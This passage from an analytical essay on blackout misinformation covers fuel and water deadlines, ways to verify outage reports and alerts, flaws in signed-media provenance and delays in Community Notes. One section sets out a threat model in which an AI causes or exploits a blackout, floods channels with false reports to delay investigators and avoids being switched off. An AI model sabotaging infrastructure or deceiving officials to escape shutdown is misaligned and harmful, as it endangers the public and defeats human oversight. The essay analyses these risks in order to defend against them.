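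Hospitals also need a plan to obtain more fuel or evacuate, according to LabCE, a training provider for laboratory staff. Each option has its own deadline:

latest time to start = hours of fuel − hours needed

If a hospital has 24 hours of fuel, a delivery takes 6 hours and an evacuation takes 12, the manager can order fuel as late as hour 18 but must begin an evacuation by hour 12. She therefore has to decide by hour 12 whether to rely on a delivery. A false report that power will return within the hour might persuade her to stay. If the supplier believes that forty other cities are also dark, it might send the tanker somewhere else.

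Nursing homes may have less time. *FAQs Round Two* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, says they must plan for another source of energy to protect residents from unsafe temperatures and store food safely, but CMS does not specify what kind of system.

How long water pressure lasts varies by town, because it depends on how much water is stored above the level of the taps. If the pumps stopped in a town with 6,000 cubic metres in a raised tank and residents used 500 an hour, the tank would last 12 hours. It would last only six if people heard that the blackout would continue for three weeks and doubled their use by filling baths and buckets. A false report about the blackout's duration can therefore make the water run out sooner, as well as delay the people trying to restore pumping in time. Food spoils more predictably. By a common rule of thumb, it stays safe for about four hours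 in a closed refrigerator and about two days in a full freezer.

The time needed to restore power varies just as widely. Engineers did it within six hours in Ukraine in 2015 and within 16 hours in Spain in 2025, but needed more than 100 hours in Berlin, where a fire had destroyed cables. A hospital with a day's fuel could have kept running through the first two blackouts without a delivery, but not the third. Days of confusion would therefore do the most harm when the physical damage takes days to repair.

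### The first 72 hours

Suppose the transformer in the invented province can't be repaired and much of the province has no power for three days. The timing would vary, but the decisions might come in roughly this order.

| Hours after the failure | Begins as soon as the lights go out, or follows from it | Waits for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **0 to 1** | Hospital generators start; engineers look for the fault | Sending generators from the next province (extent) |
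| **1 to 6** | Crews reconnect homes through undamaged lines | Reconnecting equipment that an intruder may have altered (cause) |
| **6 to 12** | Hospitals order fuel and postpone operations | Dividing scarce fuel between towns (extent and duration) |
| **12 to 24** | Care homes move residents out of cold rooms | Evacuating a hospital to one that has power (extent and duration) |
| **24 to 48** | Households and shops throw away spoiled food | Deciding where to send water tankers and open shelters (extent) |
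| **48 to 72** | Crews install temporary equipment | Accusing another government or switching off a suspected AI system (cause) |

Most of the delayed decisions belong to people who can't see the province for themselves, or who need information that nobody could get by looking at a blacked-out street. But some decisions don't have to wait. Players in the RAND exercises identified "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever is responsible, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. If officials isolated the right data centre on the first evening, the AI would gain little from a week of argument about China.

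Uncertainty can also make officials act too soon. Players who did not know whether more attacks were coming said this would push them towards more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones. Confused officials might therefore act quickly against the wrong country before they had decided whether to switch off the AI.

### Would an AI be better off keeping quiet?

Many false reports would attract investigators and suggest that someone caused the blackout deliberately, so an AI that had caused it would do better to send none and let people blame faulty equipment. Imagine an engineer who finds a burnt-out transformer and thinks there is a 5% chance of sabotage, or odds of 1 to 19. If she thinks coordinated false reports are 20 times as likely after sabotage as after an accident, seeing them raises the odds to 20 to 19, or about 51%.

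The flood would be weaker evidence of sabotage if hoaxers often took advantage of ordinary blackouts. It also wouldn't show who had sent it, any more than the #DCblackout posts did. And if the damage was obviously deliberate, as in Berlin, the sabotage would be clear even without the flood.

Another objection is that repair crews don't need the public to agree on the cause of a blackout. Spanish and Portuguese engineers restored nearly everyone's power while people were still arguing about whether hackers or solar panels were to blame. This is a good reason to expect little from the first gain, at least for repairs. The other gains depend on investigators and governments, so confusion about the cause may be enough to produce them. That confusion could also slow repairs if engineers suspected an intruder.

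The most serious objection is that a system capable of all this would probably have better options. Carlsmith lists electrical grids among the automated infrastructure that a power-seeking AI might control relatively easily, and a working grid would usually be more useful to it than a dead one. Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to begin by making themselves useful and looking harmless, whereas a blackout would make people look for threats.

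But this assumes that the system is patient and broadly capable. A system that was about to be switched off might have no time to win its developers' trust. One that was good at writing false reports but bad at most other things might have few options besides exploiting somebody else's blackout. A system might also cause a blackout because its builders had designed it to attack infrastructure, even if the blackout did nothing to increase its power. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) warns that states could lose control of fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations.

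An outage could also cut the electricity and networks that the AI needs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests research into shutting down parts of the grid to stop an AI that has spread across personal computers. A blackout caused by the AI might have the same effect on it as a shutdown ordered by a government as a last resort.

This matters less if the AI runs in a data centre far from the province, although it would still lose contact with computers in the blacked-out area. A larger blackout would put it at greater risk. A small, distant outage would be safest for the AI and easiest to hide among false reports, but it would also occupy the fewest officials and give the AI the least time.

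## How can true reports be made believable again?

Confusion about a blackout lasts only until the people who have to act can tell true reports from false ones. In the invented province, the grid company and the authorities would have to sort the reports they receive and then tell the public their findings in a way that people believe. Recognising AI-generated material would help surprisingly little with either task.

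### One report per address

If the grid company accepted only one outage report from each customer account, a liar couldn't use several thousand social media accounts to report false outages. To fake an outage on a street, the liar would have to take over the customer accounts of people who live there, which is much slower than writing posts.

Linking reports to customer accounts would also make reporting harder for honest people. Few customers remember their electricity company password during a blackout. The company could recognise their phone numbers instead, but callers can fake those. Lodgers, hotel guests and tenants whose landlord pays the bill have no account, and a block of sixty flats on one account would count as a single customer. The company would therefore need to keep a line open for people it can't verify and check their reports more slowly.

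The power company could also ring customers itself instead of waiting for reports, using phone numbers it held before the blackout. In the invented country of 500 districts, ringing 20 randomly chosen customers in each district would take 10,000 calls, which an automatic system could handle. Because liars can't choose whom the company rings, someone who controlled 1% of customer accounts would answer only about 1% of the calls, even if they had written 95% of the posts.

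People in dark homes will often fail to answer because their phones have stopped working. Suppose half the homes in a district are dark and people there are half as likely to pick up. Only a third of those who answer will then report an outage, so the company would underestimate it. But silence is evidence too. If 40% of customers normally answer, the chance that none of 20 would do so is:

0.6²⁰ ≈ 1 in 27,000

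A district where nobody picks up is therefore worth visiting, at least in the evening. At three in the morning, unanswered calls would be much weaker evidence of a blackout. The calls would also add traffic to a failing phone network, and some customers would take them for a scam. Where homes have smart meters, pinging the meters is cheaper and quicker.

A social media platform could rank posts about an outage by the strength of the evidence that the writer lives nearby. A resident with 60 followers would appear above a celebrity in another country. This ranking would push visitors and people who hide their location down the list, and the platform would have to hold location data that the police could demand. The ranking would also favour an AI agent that had spent a year posing as a resident, so physical evidence of location should count for more than an account's history.

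Finally, the company could publish its own figures for outsiders to compare with internet traffic and other measurements. The figures would be most useful if they gave the number of customers without power in each small district, the time of the reading and the number of meters that had not reported, so that nobody mistook missing data for working power. The company would have to group homes to protect privacy, and its website would have to handle a surge of visitors. The figures could also show attackers which of their targets mattered most. Residents without an internet connection could not read them, but people outside the province need them more.

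### Telling people what has happened

Once the company knows what has failed, it has several ways to tell people.

| | Speed and reach | How a liar could interfere | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cell broadcast** | Seconds; most phones near a working mast | Fake screenshots of alerts | People without a working phone or mast |
| **Broadcast radio** | Minutes; a whole region | Hacking a station | People without a battery or car radio |
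| **Agreed spokespeople** | As fast as the media carry them | Deepfakes of them | People who distrust their employer |
| **In-person notice** | Hours or days; one street at a time | Impostors, one street at a time | Remote homes |

In a cell broadcast, a mast sends one message to every phone in range at once. This avoids sending thousands of separate texts, so the alerts can reach a whole country without overloading the phone system, as Fortune (2021) reported of an American test. Users can opt out of most of these alerts. *Oct. 4 national emergency alert test won't turn you into a zombie* (Cercone, 2023) explains that the phones' distinctive sound and vibration are meant to make the alerts accessible to people with disabilities.

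People who switch their phones off to save battery can miss an alert. In the 2023 American test, anyone who switched their phone on after a 30-minute window did not get the message (Fortune, 2023). During a long blackout, the authorities could repeat the alert on the hour and say so in the first message, so that people knew when to switch their phones on. They would have to send that first message before the phone masts' batteries ran down.

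Radio reached many people in Spain after that point, but it can also carry fakes. Beaty notes that hackers put a fake declaration of martial law by President Putin on the air in Russian border regions in 2023.

Naming spokespeople before an emergency would have let journalists see that the man in the grid company's jacket was not one of them. A deepfake of a named spokesperson would still fool journalists unless they called her back on a number they already had. Having few spokespeople also delays official statements, since each has to wait for engineers to confirm the facts.

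In-person notice is the hardest to fake in bulk but by far the slowest. If 100 officers each visited 60 homes an hour, they would need about 133 hours to reach all 800,000 homes. In about an hour, they could each put up four notices at shops and fire stations, or 400 in total, but residents would have to go out to read them.

Official messages can start rumours. The American authorities announced their November 2026 alert test in September, but people still took it as a sign of catastrophe, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *National Outages, Emergency Alerts Become Fodder for Doomsday Conspiracy Theories*. The emergency agency, FEMA, replied on Facebook that "there is no secret emergency happening here". Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist quoted in the article, warned against reading too much into viral posts, because most conspiracy theories fade.

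Beaty also wants authorities to announce the end of an emergency as deliberately as its beginning. This would help late on the first night, when false posts that the power is back are most believable. A neighbouring governor who expected a formal all-clear would have a reason to keep his generators on the road until it came.

### What a signed photograph proves

Technology companies have put much of their effort into signing media. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes a standard for attaching a record, called a Content Credential, to a photograph or video. The record can state which device or program made the file, when and where it was made, and how it was edited. A signature ties the record to the file, so software can detect later changes to either. In October 2023, a Leica became the first consumer camera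 to add these records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and Goldman (2025) reported that Google's Pixel 10 phones would support them too.

A valid record shows that a signer on an approved list vouched for it and that nobody has since altered the protected parts, but the picture may still be false. C2PA (2025) acknowledges this limit and calls the system "not a cure-all for misinformation". For example, someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake picture on a screen.

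The time and place recorded in a signed file can be falsified. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports replacing the trusted timestamp on a signed file without detection. It also reports changing the location on a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro, after which an approved checking program displayed the false location. This was possible because the phone leaves the location unprotected so that users can remove it for privacy. These flaws matter in a blackout because the usual question is whether a genuine picture of a dark street was taken in that town on that evening. Someone might exploit them to present a photograph of an earlier outage as a current one.

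Approved programs also gave conflicting results. After a photographer showed that a Nikon camera could be made to sign an AI image, Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one program still showed the signature as valid, another showed it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for journalism or legal evidence, though they consider the idea promising.

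During a blackout, a phone may be unable to get a trusted timestamp, because it normally has to contact a server over the internet to get one. C2PA allows a phone to sign a picture offline and add the timestamp later, but that timestamp would prove only that the picture existed by the time the phone reconnected, perhaps the next morning.

Most provenance records never reach the viewer. C2PA's security guidance says the standard does not protect against removal of the whole record, and a screenshot is enough to remove it. Platforms remove records too. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, reporters posted a signed AI video to eight platforms. None kept the record, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was artificial.

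Labels on AI material are also unreliable. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169. A second audit in March 2026 found that labelling was still inconsistent. Instagram recognised some images made by Meta's AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not because they ignored the type of label Meta used, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media.

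One remedy is to add an invisible watermark to the file and store a fingerprint of it, so that software can find the lost record. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and its partners call this a "durable" credential. A watermark survives more changes than an attached record does, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026).

Until such records are common, a missing one is almost no evidence of fakery. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) says that it leaves the origin unresolved. Suppose 5% of genuine clips still have their record when they reach an editor in another country, as do 1% of fakes, thanks to stolen certificates. Then:

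likelihood ratio of a missing record = 95% ÷ 99% ≈ 0.96

Suppose someone thinks a clip has a 50% chance of being genuine. Her estimate would fall to 49% if the clip had no valid signed record and rise to 83% if it had one. So she can reasonably give signed clips more weight, but if she accepted only those, she would reject 95% of the genuine ones.

If wider adoption meant that 95% of genuine clips kept their signed record, the chance that an unsigned clip was genuine would fall from 50% to about 5%. A resident with an old phone, or one who had removed the record for her own safety, would then find it very hard to convince anyone.

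### Corrections after the rumour

During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in autumn 2024, FEMA ran a "Rumor Response" page to debunk false claims. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that many of the claims kept spreading. Some hindered relief work and endangered the people doing it. The page may still have helped, because nobody knows how far the claims would have spread without it. Journalists and local officials may also use such a page even if few other people read it.

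The same report tested Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The test covered 50 false posts about the hurricanes, which together had more than 111 million views. Only 10% of the posts received a visible note, typically about 46 hours after they were published.

Notes do work when people see them. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, studied 237,677 posts and estimated that a displayed note cut later reposts by 62%. But the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and on average a post had collected half of its reposts within 6.25 hours. If reposts keep halving at that rate, the share still to come after t hours is:

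share still to come = 0.5^(t ÷ 6.25)

After 18.1 hours, about 13% of a post's reposts are still to come, so a typical note would prevent only about 8% of all reposts. A note displayed after one hour would prevent about 55%. The formula is rough, but it agrees with an estimate cited in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) that a post has reached 80% of its audience after 15 hours.

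The delay comes partly from writing the note and partly from rating it. For posts about health, the first note took a median of 10.4 hours and the rating another 7.2, according to *Beyond the Crowd* (2025). AI can shorten only the writing. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of the notes written by AI and 8.9% of those written by people, but volunteers took about six hours to reach a decision on either kind. If an AI wrote a note as soon as a false outage report appeared, and the note was one of the few that X displayed, it would prevent roughly a third of the reposts.

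Reusing notes can also save time. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) took 340 claims that had received notes on X and found 140 of them repeated on Bluesky, a rival site. Almost half of the matching posts appeared after a helpful note existed. When their software labelled a note as applicable, it was right about 73% of the time.

Reusing notes this way would be risky in a blackout. Arora and colleagues point out that a note may describe circumstances at the time of the original post without saying when it stops being true. A note that a city has power could be correct at seven in the evening. If the software attached it to a real outage report from the same city at nine, readers would see a false denial that the crowd had approved.

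Ordinary users respond much faster. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which 99.3% of misleading posts received a debunking reply within two hours. But people who post false reports can also reply "this is fake" to true ones, so a reader outside the province would find that reply under both.

Community Notes are harder to manipulate because contributors need a verified phone number and at least six months on X, but it can still happen. After an influencer asked more than 100,000 followers to vote against a note on a post about Hurricane Milton, unhelpful ratings surged within an hour, and the note later disappeared. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, though not necessarily because of manipulation.

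### Training people to judge pictures

Since warnings about fakes can lower trust in real news, training has to teach people to tell the two apart. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) tested five kinds of training with 1,200 Americans. Without training, participants correctly identified 61.3% of AI-made images. Written tips about common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised this to 68.8%, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74.3%. The other three kinds, a game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how image generators work, made no clear difference.

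The paper's claim, in its abstract, that the training left trust in real pictures intact is less certain. People who had seen the illustrated tips recognised 80% of real photographs, while untrained people recognised 84%. That gap could be due to chance, but the experiment could not rule out a drop of nine percentage points. Two weeks later, none of the five trained groups was significantly better at spotting fakes than untrained people.

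Beaty suggests teaching people about common fakes before the hurricane or wildfire season. The two-week result suggests that these lessons would need repeating, especially since a transformer can fail at any time of year. Even fresh training would help only a little if fakes greatly outnumbered genuine pictures. Someone with the illustrated tips who saw 10 genuine pictures and 190 fakes would accept about 8 genuine ones and 49 fakes. Learning whom to call in the affected area would probably help more.

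### When the authority calls a true report false

Many of these methods give more power to the grid company and the government, and either may want to hide its own failure. Beaty proposes a "crisis mode", building on a crisis mechanism in EU law, in which platforms slow the spread of unverified posts and put official information first. But he also notes that official government channels have posted AI falsehoods in recent wars. If the province's grid company had neglected its transformers and called the first reports "misinformation", a platform in crisis mode might bury the residents' posts and promote the company's false denial.

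Authorities have punished people for true warnings. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about the disease later named COVID-19. Officials can also deny a true report in good faith because they have not yet heard about the failure. Saying that they have not confirmed a report would be safer than calling it false. Spain's prime minister was similarly cautious on the day of the Iberian blackout, when he refused to rule out any cause.

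Independent data make a false official denial riskier. If a company denied a blackout of 800,000 homes, grid frequency, internet traffic and satellite images would all show that it had happened. These data might miss an outage in one small town, and they cannot show whether neglect caused an outage. Crowdsourced outage sites are useful despite their mistakes, because the company cannot delete complaints from them.

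Detailed official figures also give people something to check. Suppose the company lists 490 of the 500 districts as lit, but 49 of those are really dark. If journalists rang a hospital or shop in 20 of the listed districts, chosen at random, the chance that they would find at least one dark district is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

If the company had lied about only one district, the chance of finding the lie would be about 4%. But residents there would know, and could point to a specific false entry. A statement that the network is "running normally" gives them no such specific claim to disprove.

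The company could still alter its figures before publishing them, so someone else should receive the meter readings directly. In Britain, a separate company runs the smart meter network and could copy each outage alert to the regulator, although many homes still have no smart meter.
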